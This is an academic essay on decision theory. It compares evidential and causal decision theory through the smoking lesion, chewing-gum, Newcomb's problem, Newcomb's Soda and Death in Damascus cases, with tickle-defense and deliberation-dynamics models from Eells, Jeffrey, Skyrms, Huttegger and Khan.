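Treutlein and Oesterheld exempt problems of this kind from their charge of incoherence, but Eells and Ahmed argue that we can ignore them. In a passage that Neal quotes, Eells reasons that once we fix a rational agent's probabilities and desires, the common cause makes no difference to which act is rational for her. He says it also makes no difference to which decision rule a rational agent uses. She can therefore believe that the common cause influences rational people only through their probabilities and desires.

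Neal objects that this works only if everyone involved has already found the correct decision theory, and that being generally sensible and trying to decide rationally isn't enough. The long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that many thoughtful people are wrong about decision theory, whichever side is right, and can stay wrong for decades. A gene could influence which mistakes people make.

Eells could answer that his argument is only about what a rational agent should believe about herself. If she is sure that she is fully rational, a gene that leads other people into error doesn't matter to her. But she would also have to know which rule a rational person uses. Someone who is confident of her own rationality but undecided between EDT and CDT could treat her final decision as evidence of which way the gene has pushed her.

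Ahmed argues, in a passage Neal also quotes, that a realistic lesion would cause smoking among people who had never heard of it as well as among those who knew what it did. People who had never heard of it would not see smoking as a sign of anything, so EDT and CDT would give them the same advice. A lesion that only made them prefer one rule to the other would therefore not affect their smoking. If the lesion does make them smoke, it must work in some other way, most plausibly through desire.

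This is a good argument about the familiar smoking lesion case, and Neal accepts it for the version Ahmed has in mind. But Neal describes a population in which nobody is uninformed. At some time in the past, everyone believed that smoking was correlated with cancer without causing it, though there was then no correlation. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer, and some smoked while others refrained. Researchers later found that smoking and cancer had become correlated, and a randomized trial showed that smoking was not the cause. Interviews revealed no difference in beliefs and desires between smokers and non-smokers.

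The only explanation left seems to be that something affects both a person's risk of cancer and the decision rule they use, whether or not they are aware of using one. Neal admits that this story is implausible, but thinks it is not much more implausible than the usual one. The initial false belief gives followers of EDT a reason to abstain from smoking before there is any real correlation. Once they abstain, a lesion that makes people more likely to follow CDT can produce the correlation they feared. People could then settle into the pattern in which smoking is evidence of a higher risk of cancer.

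### Knowing one's own decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues give the decision rule a variable of its own in their graphs, with an arrow from the rule to the act. Adding the gene gives

act ← decision rule ← gene → death

Another arrow runs into the act from the agent's beliefs and desires. Knowing the rule blocks the path through the rule, but knowing her beliefs and desires does not. An agent might notice that she tends to decide by asking which act would be the best news, just as a smoker can notice a craving.

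Take someone who knows that she follows EDT in the chewing-gum population. Only 20 per cent of people like her have the gene. If the gene influences chewing only through the rule, that figure is the same whether she chews or not, so

P(death | chew & follows EDT) = 0.2 × 0.89 + 0.8 × 0.08 ≈ 0.24

P(death | not chew & follows EDT) = 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.11 ≈ 0.29

EDT now recommends chewing. If all its followers knew that they followed it, they would all chew, and chewing would no longer be a sign of anything. An agent who knows her rule as well as her beliefs and desires may also be able to predict her own act with certainty, which raises the earlier problem of acts with probability zero. The figures above assume that she might still slip, and that people with the gene slip no more often than people without it.

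EDT therefore forbids gum only if its followers are unsure which rule they follow, or if the gene also affects how they apply EDT. Neither is hard to imagine. In Neal's story, everybody believes that they are rational, but people with the lesion think it is rational to smoke and people without it think the same of abstaining. A person who finds both arguments attractive may not discover which she trusts until she acts. This kind of ignorance is more believable than failing to notice an overwhelming desire, because most people have never asked themselves whether they follow EDT or CDT, and many who have are still undecided.

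### Whether the statistics apply to an informed chooser

Another reply on behalf of EDT is that the correlation may not hold among people who have read both studies and are wondering what their choice would reveal. The people in Yudkowsky's first study had chewed gum, or not, before anyone published the results. They knew nothing of CGTA, so none of them refused gum to avoid bad news.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a blog post that defends evidential reasoning, focuses on how well a study's subjects represent people who act knowing its results. It separates this from how accurately the study describes the subjects themselves. The post concludes that refusing gum would be pointless if the subjects did not know that the gene tends to make people chew, because a person who refuses for evidential reasons is doing something that none of them did, and we can assume that she is equally likely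 to do it with or without the gene. If the subjects knew as much as she does, the post holds that the correlation applies to her and that she should refuse. It also allows for intermediate cases, such as subjects who had heard rumours.

She can decide without settling this question completely. Suppose half of all people have CGTA, and in the study 80 per cent of chewers and 20 per cent of non-chewers had it. If the correlation holds for informed people, chewing raises her probability of death by about 0.44. If it doesn't hold at all, chewing lowers that probability by 0.065. Assuming that her choice is not itself evidence about whether the correlation holds, EDT recommends gum only if she is at least 87 per cent sure that it doesn't. That threshold is fairly demanding, but she might reasonably reach it if the subjects chewed from habit and she is choosing after a careful look at the table.

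Unlike the tickle defense, this reply does not assume that the agent can feel an urge, and it applies even when the gene acts on something other than desire. But it depends on facts about the study that a critic can change. To rule the reply out, Neal describes a population in which everyone is already informed.

### Newcomb's Soda

A second example of Yudkowsky's, which *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* discusses at length, shows how much can depend on what earlier subjects knew. A participant in a double-blind trial drinks one of two sodas without knowing which. One causes a strong but subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other causes such a desire for vanilla. She then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. She receives $1,000,000 if she drank the soda that causes the desire for chocolate, and $1,000 if she eats vanilla. Each soda is equally likely, and 90 per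 cent of participants choose the flavour that matches their soda.

CDT recommends vanilla, since the choice can't change what she drank. EDT seems to recommend chocolate, because its expected value is $900,000 and vanilla's is $101,000, the same as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten. The tickle defense doesn't apply, because the soda influences the choice through a desire that participants can't detect.

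According to the post, the participant should eat chocolate unless earlier participants were unaware of any connection between the sodas and the ice creams, and the description of the trial suggests that they all knew. The post then argues that EDT wins more money, because if all but one in a million participants matched, a person who played a million times and always chose chocolate could expect to win the million 999,999 times.

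That can't be right if the sodas are assigned at random. A person who always chooses chocolate will have drunk the chocolate soda in about half of her games, because her policy has no effect on the assignment. She will average $500,000, while a person who always chooses vanilla will average $501,000. The figure of 999,999 doesn't apply to her, because it covers only participants whose choices vary with the soda.

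A commenter on the post makes a related objection. If many participants had used EDT or CDT, they would all have chosen their ice cream without regard to the soda, and there would have been no correlation. The correlation is therefore evidence that most participants did not use either theory, whatever they had heard about the trial.

This weakens the post's claim that the correlation applies to anyone who knows no more than the earlier participants did. The soda must also influence which flavour people take when they have that information and *reason from it*. It could do so by making the desire strong enough to outweigh the money, by making participants more receptive to one decision theory, or by making their hands go to a flavour they had not chosen. We can't tell from the 90 per cent match rate which of these is happening, and the right advice depends on the answer.

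The example also raises a problem about timing. In a passage quoted in the post, Yudkowsky points out that a follower of EDT would rather commit to vanilla before she drinks, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get. After she drinks, EDT may recommend chocolate, so she would want to prevent herself from following the advice she expects from EDT later. The post's answer is that if all participants made such commitments, those who committed to vanilla would still mostly get the vanilla soda. This answer fails because a commitment made before a random assignment cannot indicate how the assignment will turn out.

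### Price and the agent's own reasons

The philosopher Huw Price also holds that population statistics can fail to apply to someone who is deliberating, but he bases this on her reasons rather than on the history of the study. *Egan and Agents* explains his view with his example of Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Doctors have discovered that a pre-migraine state in the body causes people to eat chocolate and, later, to have a migraine, and that chocolate itself does not cause migraines.

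In the paper, Coco's credence that he is in this state is 0.9 if he eats chocolate and 0.2 if he doesn't. A migraine is certain if he is in the state and impossible if he isn't. If the chocolate is worth 1 unit and a migraine −100, EDT seems to value eating at −89 and declining at −20.

Price would say that the −20 is calculated from the wrong credence. The figure of 0.2 describes everyone who declines chocolate, and most of them presumably decline because they don't want any. Coco would decline only to avoid the news that he is in the pre-migraine state, a reason that has nothing to do with his being free of that state. The principle of total evidence requires him to take into account that he belongs to this special group of abstainers. Coco has no idea how many people in the group are in the pre-migraine state, so Price thinks he should disregard the correlation and eat the chocolate because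 he will enjoy it.

*Egan and Agents* objects that this throws away too much of what Coco knows. He still knows that people who eat chocolate are usually in the pre-migraine state, and that the state would explain why he finds chocolate so appealing. But he can't assume that he is less likely to be in the state if he declines in order to avoid bad news. If we therefore set his credence that he is in the state at 0.9 given either act, eating is worth −89 and declining −90, so EDT recommends eating without Coco having to ignore anything he knows.

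The paper uses an example from the philosopher Andy Egan to show why discarding the whole correlation is dangerous. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Most people think he shouldn't press it, and EDT agrees. On Price's view, Paul's reason for refraining would put him in a special group too, and if he therefore ignored the connection between pressing and psychopathy, he would have no reason not to press. One could save Price's main idea by discarding only the credence that is in doubt. As long as Paul cares only about who dies, he needs to know how likely he is to be a psychopath if he presses, and his reason for refraining doesn't affect that. He doesn't need to know how likely he is to be one if he refrains, because then the button kills nobody.

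Price holds that Coco faces a genuine decision only if he expects his choice to depend on his beliefs and desires. Coco can't also accept that eating chocolate is correlated with the pre-migraine state whatever his reasons for eating or declining. If Price is right, a deliberating agent can't believe that a cause of her choice bypasses her reasons. She has to accept something like the mental causation premise about herself, even if an observer has grounds to reject it.

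This is persuasive for a cause that overrides decisions, since there is little point in deliberating about something that will happen anyway, but less so for a cause that influences reasoning. A person can't decide what to do while believing that her reasons make no difference, but she can easily believe that they do and that her upbringing or genes affect which reasons impress her. Neal's smoker could believe the same about the lesion and still deliberate.

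### What EDT should advise when the route is real

Suppose that a gene influences which decision theory people find convincing, that the correlation holds among informed people, and that the agent can't tell which theory she follows. Her probability of death is 0.73 if she chews gum and 0.29 if she doesn't. EDT recommends that she refuse the gum, and the tickle defense gives her no reason to do otherwise.

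Neal thinks smoking is still the right choice in his version of the case, because the agent knows the causal structure. He argues that if we noticed that people who make good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones, nobody would try to avoid cancer by deciding badly. If non-smokers asked a dying smoker why her cleverness had not saved her, she could answer that she had the lesion through no fault of her own. He is less sure that she could tell the non-smokers they should have done better, since without the lesion they would have needed an unusual effort to see what she saw.

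Neal also asks how someone who smokes in the craving case could justify abstaining in this one. An evidentialist can answer that a smoker who notices her craving already has the bad news, while an agent unsure of her decision rule has yet to receive it. Neal suspects that people favour smoking in the craving case for causal reasons and add the tickle defense afterwards as an explanation. The craving case can't test this, because both theories recommend smoking there. The decision-rule case could, but it is so far from ordinary experience that a confident reaction to it is weaker evidence.

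Neal's objection about information is more troublesome. He argues that EDT would have an agent pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion, even though she would smoke after either result. In the chewing-gum case, an agent who is nearly certain that she will refuse gum has a probability of death of about 0.29. If she takes the test and then chews, the probability is about 0.24, so the test is worth having even though no result would change what she does next. Ahmed, replying to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem, says that the agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information, because her acts are symptoms only before she gets it. That explains why the advice changes, but she is still paying for information that she will not use.

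An evidentialist who takes one box may accept all this as part of the theory. But Yudkowsky points out a difference between the two problems that makes it harder to defend refusing gum by analogy with taking one box. If someone could bind herself to take one box before the predictor examined her, doing so would cause him to put the million in it, so even a follower of CDT would want to bind herself. Nobody has a similar reason to bind herself to refuse gum, since she has had her genes from birth. Of 10,000 followers of EDT in the chewing-gum population, 2,860 would die if they all refused and 2,420 if they all chewed. The advice to refuse is therefore a drawback of EDT, though it affects only agents who cannot tell how they make up their minds.

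## Newcomb's problem and what deliberation reveals

The predictor in Newcomb's problem examined the agent before she chose. He could have studied her desires, beliefs or habits of reasoning, without relying on a special gene. If what he found affects her choice only through beliefs and desires that she can identify, the tickle defense should work as it does for the smoking lesion, and EDT should recommend taking both boxes.

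### Extending the argument to the predictor

As Huttegger explains, Eells treated whatever allows the predictor to forecast the agent's choice as a common cause. It led to the forecast, and so to the contents of the closed box, and it also influences what she does now:

choice ← beliefs and desires ← what the predictor read → forecast → contents of the box

The graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape as the one for the smoking lesion. An agent who knows her metatickle learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one under EDT as well as CDT.

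Suppose, for example, that the predictor detects only which way people lean when they first hear about the boxes. Half lean towards taking one box and half towards taking both, and nine in ten of each group follow their first leaning. He puts in the million only for those who lean towards one box, so he is right nine times in ten. An agent who has forgotten her first leaning faces the usual expected values of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. An agent who remembers it can work out whether the million is there.

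| First leaning | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Towards one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Towards both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

However, if everyone remembered their first leaning and followed EDT, they would all take both boxes, and this predictor would be right only half the time. His record must therefore come mostly from people who didn't reason this way. A defender of EDT can accept this and say the record doesn't apply to a more reflective agent. A critic can instead stipulate that the record covers reflective people too, in which case the predictor must be basing his predictions on something other than their first leaning.

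In Newcomb's problem, it also matters more which beliefs the metatickle describes, because the agent's beliefs about what is in the box change during deliberation, and EDT's recommendation depends on them. We therefore need to know which beliefs deliberation leads to.

### Jeffrey's final credences and ratifiability

In 1981, Jeffrey gave a version of the defense that did not depend on a common cause. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, he held that an agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, not those she started with. By then she knows almost everything about her choice that the act would reveal, so the act should give her little or no further evidence about the prediction.

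He turned this idea into a test for decisions. A decision is *ratifiable* if, supposing the agent has finally made it, carrying it out has at least as high an evidential value as any other act. The test separates deciding from acting because the agent might decide to take one box and then accidentally take both. If such accidents are unrelated to the forecast, the values are as follows.

| Supposed final decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
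|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who had decided on one box would see that she could do better by taking both.

Sobel classes this as a revision of EDT, since it replaces the rule of maximizing evidential value with a rule of making ratifiable decisions. He suggests that the new rule appealed partly because it could help less sophisticated agents, who need only suppose that they have reached a decision. Jeffrey had given up the new rule by 1983. Bas van Fraassen had described a prisoner's dilemma in which an accident that stopped one prisoner from carrying out a decision would probably affect the other prisoner too. Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty if the predictor foresees accidents as well as decisions. Someone who decided to take both boxes but accidentally took one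 would probably find the million, so only the decision to take one box would be ratifiable.

Sobel thought van Fraassen's example somewhat far-fetched and preferred his own, in which a man is nearly sure that the popcorn vendor has sold out but thinks an unnoticed signal will make him go if there is popcorn. If he has decided to go, only something like a passing truck could stop him. Whether a truck passes is unrelated to whether there is popcorn, so going is still best and the decision is ratifiable. If he had decided to stay but went anyway, the most likely explanation would be that the signal had moved him, which would mean that there was popcorn. Going therefore has the higher evidential value even given a decision to stay, so the decision to stay, though sensible, is not ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense.

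Part of the trouble is that the test measures value evidentially. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) counts an act as ratifiable if no alternative has a higher *causal* expected value, given that the agent performs it. Given that the man stays, there is almost certainly no popcorn, so going would be a mistake and staying is ratifiable. Given that he goes, there almost certainly is popcorn, so going is ratifiable too. This definition no longer excludes the sensible act, but it doesn't select it either. It also uses the causal concepts that Jeffrey had hoped to avoid.

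In *The Popcorn Problem* (1989), a paper devoted to Sobel's criticism, Eells denied that the popcorn case was a counterexample to EDT or to his own theory of deliberation. Sobel had already conceded part of the argument in *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988). He found it plausible that ideal agents who attend to their metatickles would never face a Newcomb problem that divided EDT from CDT, but argued that this fails in some cases where no act is dominant. He added that ideal followers of the two theories would *hope* for different things in some cases where the act is someone else's, or where there is no act at all. Knowing one's own mind does not remove this difference, which matters if a theory of choice should fit with a theory of what to want.

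Philosophers also added ratifiability to CDT, which according to Schwarz was a popular response to problem cases in the early 1980s. Eells and the philosopher William Harper used an example with three options, A, B and C, in which a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose C.

| | C forecast | C not forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

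Only B is ratifiable. Someone who chose A would expect that the predictor had not forecast C, and would wish she had chosen B. Someone who chose C would wish she had chosen A. Eells and Harper therefore thought B was right. But CDT recommends A to an agent who begins more than 50 per cent confident that the predictor forecast C. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* defends that recommendation, arguing that a ratifiable choice is only one that the agent would remain happy with, which is pleasant but not essential for the best choice. EDT favours C, which is worth almost 4 if the predictor is nearly always right. So the rule of choosing a ratifiable option, which gives the causal answer in Newcomb's problem, can disagree with both theories elsewhere.

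### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey at first explained how an agent gets from her initial beliefs to the end of deliberation. In the early 1980s, Skyrms proposed a model of the process. Under what Huttegger calls Skyrms's law of motion, the agent's probability that she will take both boxes rises while taking both boxes has the higher evidential value, falls while taking one box does, and stays the same when the values are equal. The rule makes sense for an agent who expects to follow EDT and treats the current values as her best estimates of the final ones.

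The direction depends on the gap between P(M | one box) and P(M | both boxes):

V(both boxes) − V(one box) = $1,000 − $1,000,000 × gap

Taking both boxes is better only when the gap between the two conditional probabilities is below 0.001. If those probabilities never change, the gap stays at 0.8 and the agent becomes certain that she will take one box. She is then like the smoker in Schwarz's objection, who learns from deliberating only that she is likely to smoke.

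Skyrms represented the metatickle by assuming that the gap shrinks continuously to zero as x approaches 0 or 1. The idea is that an agent who is almost certain of her choice has already learned almost everything she could learn from her act. For example, if the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), it is 0.8 when she is evenly divided.

| Probability of taking both (x) | Gap | Advantage of both boxes | x then |
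|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | $680 | Rises |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | −$30,680 | Falls |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −$799,000 | Falls |
| 0.99 | 0.032 | −$30,680 | Falls |
| 0.9999 | 0.0003 | $680 | Rises |

An agent who starts at x = 0.5 becomes steadily more confident that she will take one box. When x reaches about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the two options are equally good. If x falls below this value, taking both boxes looks better and x rises again. If x rises above it, taking one box looks better and x falls. She therefore settles there, about 99.97 per cent sure that she will take one box.

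The other stable end point is certainty that she will take both boxes. She reaches it only if her initial probability of taking both is above about 0.9997, where the gap is already small enough for taking both to look better. In this illustration, someone who begins 99 per cent sure of taking both boxes still ends up almost sure of taking one. A larger prize in the open box would leave her less sure. With $100,000 there, the gap would only have to fall below 0.1, and an agent who started at 0.5 would settle at about a 3 per cent chance of taking both.

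Skyrms described the agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", a phrase that Huttegger quotes. EDT arguably permits her to take either option, since they have equal value, whereas CDT forbids her to take only one box. The two theories therefore still disagree at the end of deliberation, even though the model includes an assumption meant to make them agree.

### Adding an urgency to decide

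Eells replied in 1984 with a model that kept the assumption about the shrinking gap but gave up Skyrms's law of motion. His agent also has an attitude toward how urgently she needs to decide, which drives her away from states of indecision in the later stages of deliberation. He argued that she would end up taking both boxes.

Huttegger objects that this is no longer a defense of EDT. EDT calculates the value of someone's acts from her preferences, and whether she rushes or procrastinates is not part of those preferences, so a theory that depends on it is a new one. He also doubts that urgency alone would lead her to take two boxes rather than one.

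The illustration supports that doubt. Skyrms's agent is 0.03 percentage points away from being certain that she will take one box, and 99.97 points away from being certain that she will take both. If she only wanted to stop wavering, she could take the one box. Taking both would look better as she approached certainty, because the gap would vanish, but that consideration is what kept her wavering before. A defender might try to keep EDT unchanged by including the disutility of delay in her utilities. But delay would lower her utility whichever option she was slow to choose, so it would give her no reason to prefer both boxes.

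### Huttegger's independence dynamics

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's law of motion but changes the assumption about the gap. He sees no reason for the correlation to disappear only as the agent becomes certain of her act. If it disappears because she learns about her own beliefs and desires, this could happen while she is still undecided. In his model, P(M | one box) and P(M | both boxes) therefore move towards each other as she deliberates, whatever the value of x. Once they are equal, they stay equal. He calls these rules the *independence dynamics*.

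Suppose, for illustration, that each stage of deliberation halves the gap, and that the two probabilities move by equal amounts.

| Stage | P(M given one box) | P(M given both) | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| 5 | 0.5125 | 0.4875 | $512,500 | $488,500 |
| 9 | 0.5008 | 0.4992 | $500,781 | $500,219 |
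| 10 | 0.5004 | 0.4996 | $500,391 | $500,609 |

For the first nine stages, taking one box has the higher value, and the agent becomes more confident that she will do so. By the tenth, taking both boxes has the higher value, and this remains true because the gap keeps shrinking. She then becomes more confident that she will take both, and eventually becomes certain of it. Huttegger shows that the same happens from almost any starting point, provided that deliberation is smooth and nothing else affects it.

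The main difference from Skyrms's model is what the agent does when the options are equally good. Skyrms's agent stops deliberating, although her act would still tell her something about the box. Huttegger asks why a rational deliberator should stop while relevant information is still available. Even if she did pause, the slightest further weakening of the correlation would make taking both boxes the better option, and she would start deliberating again. This is a convincing reason to regard Skyrms's state of indecision as fragile, *if* further thought does weaken the correlation.

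The model leaves open what she finally believes about the money. In the table she ends with a credence of 0.5 that the million is there. This is odd, because she is certain to take both boxes and knows that the predictor is right about nine in ten people who do. Huttegger points out that this value comes from the simplifying assumption that the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1. When he drops it, deliberation still ends in taking both boxes, but the final credence can differ. In one version, she becomes certain that the closed box is empty. A credence of 0.1 that the million is there would fit the predictor's record best. Khan notes that these differences affect only how much she expects to win, not what she does.

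### Agents who doubt their own effectiveness

Huttegger allows that deliberation may not remove the correlation. Deliberation may cycle without producing information, or some evidence may be beyond its reach. For example, an agent might believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. Even if she knew all her beliefs and desires, she could still take her choice to be evidence of something else the predictor had seen.

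In Huttegger's terms, such an agent does not regard herself as acting with *integrity*. An agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts as correct. Someone who thinks hidden factors also affect her choice is partly in the position of an observer watching herself. Huttegger considers this a coherent state of mind, but not the most natural setting for decision theory. He limits his reconciliation of EDT and CDT to agents who expect to be fully effective.

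Huttegger compares this with a stronger claim by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, that a person's present choice is never evidence *for her* about the past, though it may be evidence for other people or for herself later. If Ramsey was right, no one could treat her choice as a sign of the earlier forecast while making it. On Huttegger's view, she can do so when she doubts her own integrity.

CDT handles such an agent more easily, because its recommendation to take both boxes doesn't depend on the remaining correlation. Huttegger thinks she is still in an uncomfortable position. She does not believe that her beliefs and desires alone determine her choice, so she may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons. This objection seems weaker than the one against EDT, since it concerns how she sees herself rather than what she does.

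An agent with only slight doubts can end up taking one box. Huttegger is right that deliberation does not have to remove the whole correlation, but with the usual amounts it has to reduce the gap from 0.8 to below 0.001 before the agent will take both boxes. Suppose she thinks the predictor has noticed something minor that she cannot identify, and the gap stops shrinking at 0.05. The expected value of taking one box is then still $49,000 higher than that of taking both. In the model, she therefore takes both boxes only if she is almost completely confident that she has nothing left to discover about herself.

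### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did, so EDT and CDT agree once the correlation is gone. Khan applies Huttegger's model to a problem in which neither act is dominant. Gibbard and Harper introduced the problem in 1978, according to *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. In it, Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she will die if she is in the city listed in his appointment book, which reliably predicts where she will go. Survival is worth 10 units, and fleeing reduces her payoff by 1.

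| Tereza's act | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 0 | 10 |
| She flees | 9 | −1 |

If the forecast is right 99 per cent of the time, EDT values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9. Tereza will probably die either way, so she may as well spare herself the journey. CDT's recommendation changes with what she expects to do. If she expects to stay, Death is probably in Damascus and she would do better to flee, but if she expects to flee, he is probably in Aleppo and she would do better to stay, so neither act is ratifiable. Skyrms discusses a similar case, the Mean Demon, in which an agent who knew she would end up maximizing causal expected value could not assign consistent probabilities to her acts.

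Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, let Tereza deliberate until the two acts have the same causal value. Khan reports that she then flees with probability 0.474. (The payoffs in the table would instead make this probability about 0.449, since the acts have the same value when the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45. Khan's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.) Tereza could carry out this mixed answer if she had a chance device set to that probability. It is the only option she would not want to change on learning she had chosen it.

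Without such a device, she has to stay or go. Joyce holds that rational deliberation ends in a tie and that she should then *pick*, by a process that does not depend on how good the options are. Gallow, discussing a similar case with two vials, one of them poisoned by a predictor, finds this hard to accept. A person's picks are as predictable as her other choices, so picking makes it likely that she will drink the poison, and according to CDT, she should pay a little to stop her future self from picking. The causal answer that Khan targets is therefore in dispute.

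### The plane of indifference

Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that Tereza stays, and f the probability that he is there given that she flees. The evidential values are

V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f

They are equal when s + f = 0.9. Three quantities change in Huttegger's model (s, f and the probability that she flees), so we can picture each state of her deliberation as a point in a cube. The points where s + f = 0.9 form what Khan calls the *plane of indifference*. Tereza becomes more inclined to stay when the sum is above 0.9 and more inclined to flee when it is below.

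The independence dynamics requires only that s and f move towards each other. Khan thinks the most plausible version is the shortest path, on which they move by equal amounts and meet at their average. Their sum then stays constant, so deliberation cannot cross the plane. If the forecast is right 99 per cent of the time, s is 0.01 and f is 0.99. They meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, and Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. If the forecast were less reliable for people who flee, so that f was 0.8, they would meet at 0.405. Staying would then be worth 4.05 and fleeing 4.95, and she would become certain of fleeing.

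She can finish with the mixed answer on this path only if s and f add to exactly 0.9 at the start and she already gives fleeing the right probability, in which case deliberation contributes nothing to her answer.

Other paths can give different results from the same starting point. If s rises from 0.01 to meet f at 0.99, Tereza becomes sure that Death is in Aleppo and stays. If f falls from 0.99 to meet s at 0.01, she becomes sure that he is in Damascus and flees. Khan sees no reason for her to trust one of the original figures more than the other. A path ends at the mixed answer only if it is not the shortest one and s and f become equal exactly when her probability of fleeing is right. Khan thinks a reconciliation that needs such exact timing is forced.

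Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because its options are equally good when the difference between the two conditional probabilities is 0.001, or in general, the prize in the open box divided by the amount that may be in the closed one. The plane of indifference is therefore parallel to the plane on which there is no correlation, and lies just to one side of it. Every path from a strong correlation to none has to cross the plane of indifference, so the agent's path doesn't matter. In Death in Damascus, the path matters because the two planes intersect.

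Another version of the model would bring Tereza closer to the causal answer. Huttegger's rules keep s and f equal once they meet, but allow their shared value to change. Suppose it depends on how likely she thinks she is to flee, rising from 0.01 when she is sure to stay to 0.99 when she is sure to go. As she becomes more inclined to stay, Death is then more likely to be in Damascus whatever she does, and fleeing looks better. She settles at a probability of about 0.449, which is the causal equilibrium for these payoffs. But this works because she uses her confidence in each act to estimate where Death is and then evaluates both acts with that single estimate, as a deliberating causal decision theorist does. The agreement therefore comes from having her follow CDT's procedure.

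### Whether the models explain the loss of correlation

Skyrms and Huttegger both assume that the correlation weakens as the agent deliberates, though they differ over when, and they derive what she will do as a result. Neither model shows that thinking about Newcomb's problem would make her choice irrelevant to the forecast. Huttegger acknowledges this when he says that his agent *expects* the two conditional probabilities to be equal at the end of deliberation.

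In his 1990 paper, Skyrms considers an agent whose conditional probabilities change continuously and who is coherent, meaning that nobody can guarantee a profit by offering her bets she considers fair. He proves that no such model of deliberation makes the evidential and causal values agree in the end for every coherent set of initial beliefs.

His counterexample is the Nice Demon, who rewards an agent for doing what the demon predicted. Act 1 pays 1 if the demon predicted it, act 2 pays 2 if the demon predicted it, and a wrong prediction pays nothing. The agent is certain that the demon is right, and 90 per cent sure that she will choose act 1. A bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong is therefore worth nothing to her. If deliberation raised her probability that the demon was wrong, a bettor could get the bet from her for nothing and sell it back at a profit. To avoid this, she has to stay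 certain that the demon is right. Act 1 then keeps its evidential value of 1 and act 2 its value of 2, however confident she becomes about her choice. If she ends up certain of act 1, its causal value is 1 and that of act 2 is 0, so the theories still rank the acts differently.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem when the agent is certain that the predictor is infallible. She cannot come to regard her choice as irrelevant to the prediction without giving some probability to an error she had ruled out. This argument does not apply if she thinks the predictor is right nine times in ten, because she never ruled out an error. But she could still lose money in the version of Huttegger's model shown in the table. At first, she would pay 90 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the prediction is correct. By the end of her deliberation, she is certain to take both boxes and thinks there is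 an even chance that the closed one is empty, so she would sell the bet for 50 cents.

A defender can reply that any model in which deliberation has a predictable result is open to this sort of exploitation. Someone who has finished a sum can win bets against someone still working on it, and we don't conclude that arithmetic is irrational. That is fair, but we can explain why working through a sum leads to its answer, whereas these models include no account of what the agent discovers that makes the forecast independent of her choice.

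Skyrms does derive the result from one kind of self-knowledge. He proves that if an agent knows in advance that she will choose an act that maximizes expected value after any further information or thought, and knows how she would choose in each case, then she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. With an infallible predictor, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem, so she is certain from the start that she will take both and that the closed box is empty. The evidential value of taking one box is then undefined, so the theories cannot conflict.

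But this proof uses causal expected value. The agent can rule out taking one box because she knows that she will choose as CDT recommends. An agent who knew that she would always follow EDT, and who saw her choice as a sure sign of the forecast, could just as consistently be certain that she would take one box and find the million. The act an agent expects to perform therefore depends on the rule she knows she follows.

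### Evidentialists who take one box

Many evidentialists would not welcome a tickle defense that succeeded in Newcomb's problem, because they think EDT is right to disagree with CDT there. Khan names Ahmed, Terence Horgan and Horwich among those who support taking one box. Ahmed nevertheless uses the tickle defense to explain why EDT permits smoking. Yudkowsky does not defend EDT but wants the same two answers, and he designed his timeless decision theory to take one box and to agree with CDT in medical cases.

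An evidentialist who endorses both smoking in the lesion case and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem has to explain why self-knowledge removes the correlation between her choice and the lesion but not the correlation between her choice and the forecast. She can appeal to how the correlations arise. A lesion that acts through a craving has no further connection with her choice once she has noticed the craving. A predictor forecasts the choice itself, and might have a good record even with people who knew their own minds well and deliberated for a long time. If she believes he has such a record, she should not expect the correlation to disappear as she deliberates.

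Huttegger would answer that she must then doubt her own integrity. She may reply that she takes one box because people who do so usually find a million, that she fully accepts this reason, and that the predictor foresaw it would persuade her. But if she already knows her beliefs, her desires and how she weighs them, a sudden switch to both boxes need not give her any new evidence about what the predictor saw. EDT would then recommend the switch. To keep taking one box, she has to believe that switching would show she was not quite the kind of reasoner she thought she was.

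## Similar players in the prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's way of reasoning matters to her payoff because of a remarkable predictor. Another person who reasons much as she does could have the same effect, and people deal with each other far more often than with such predictors.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

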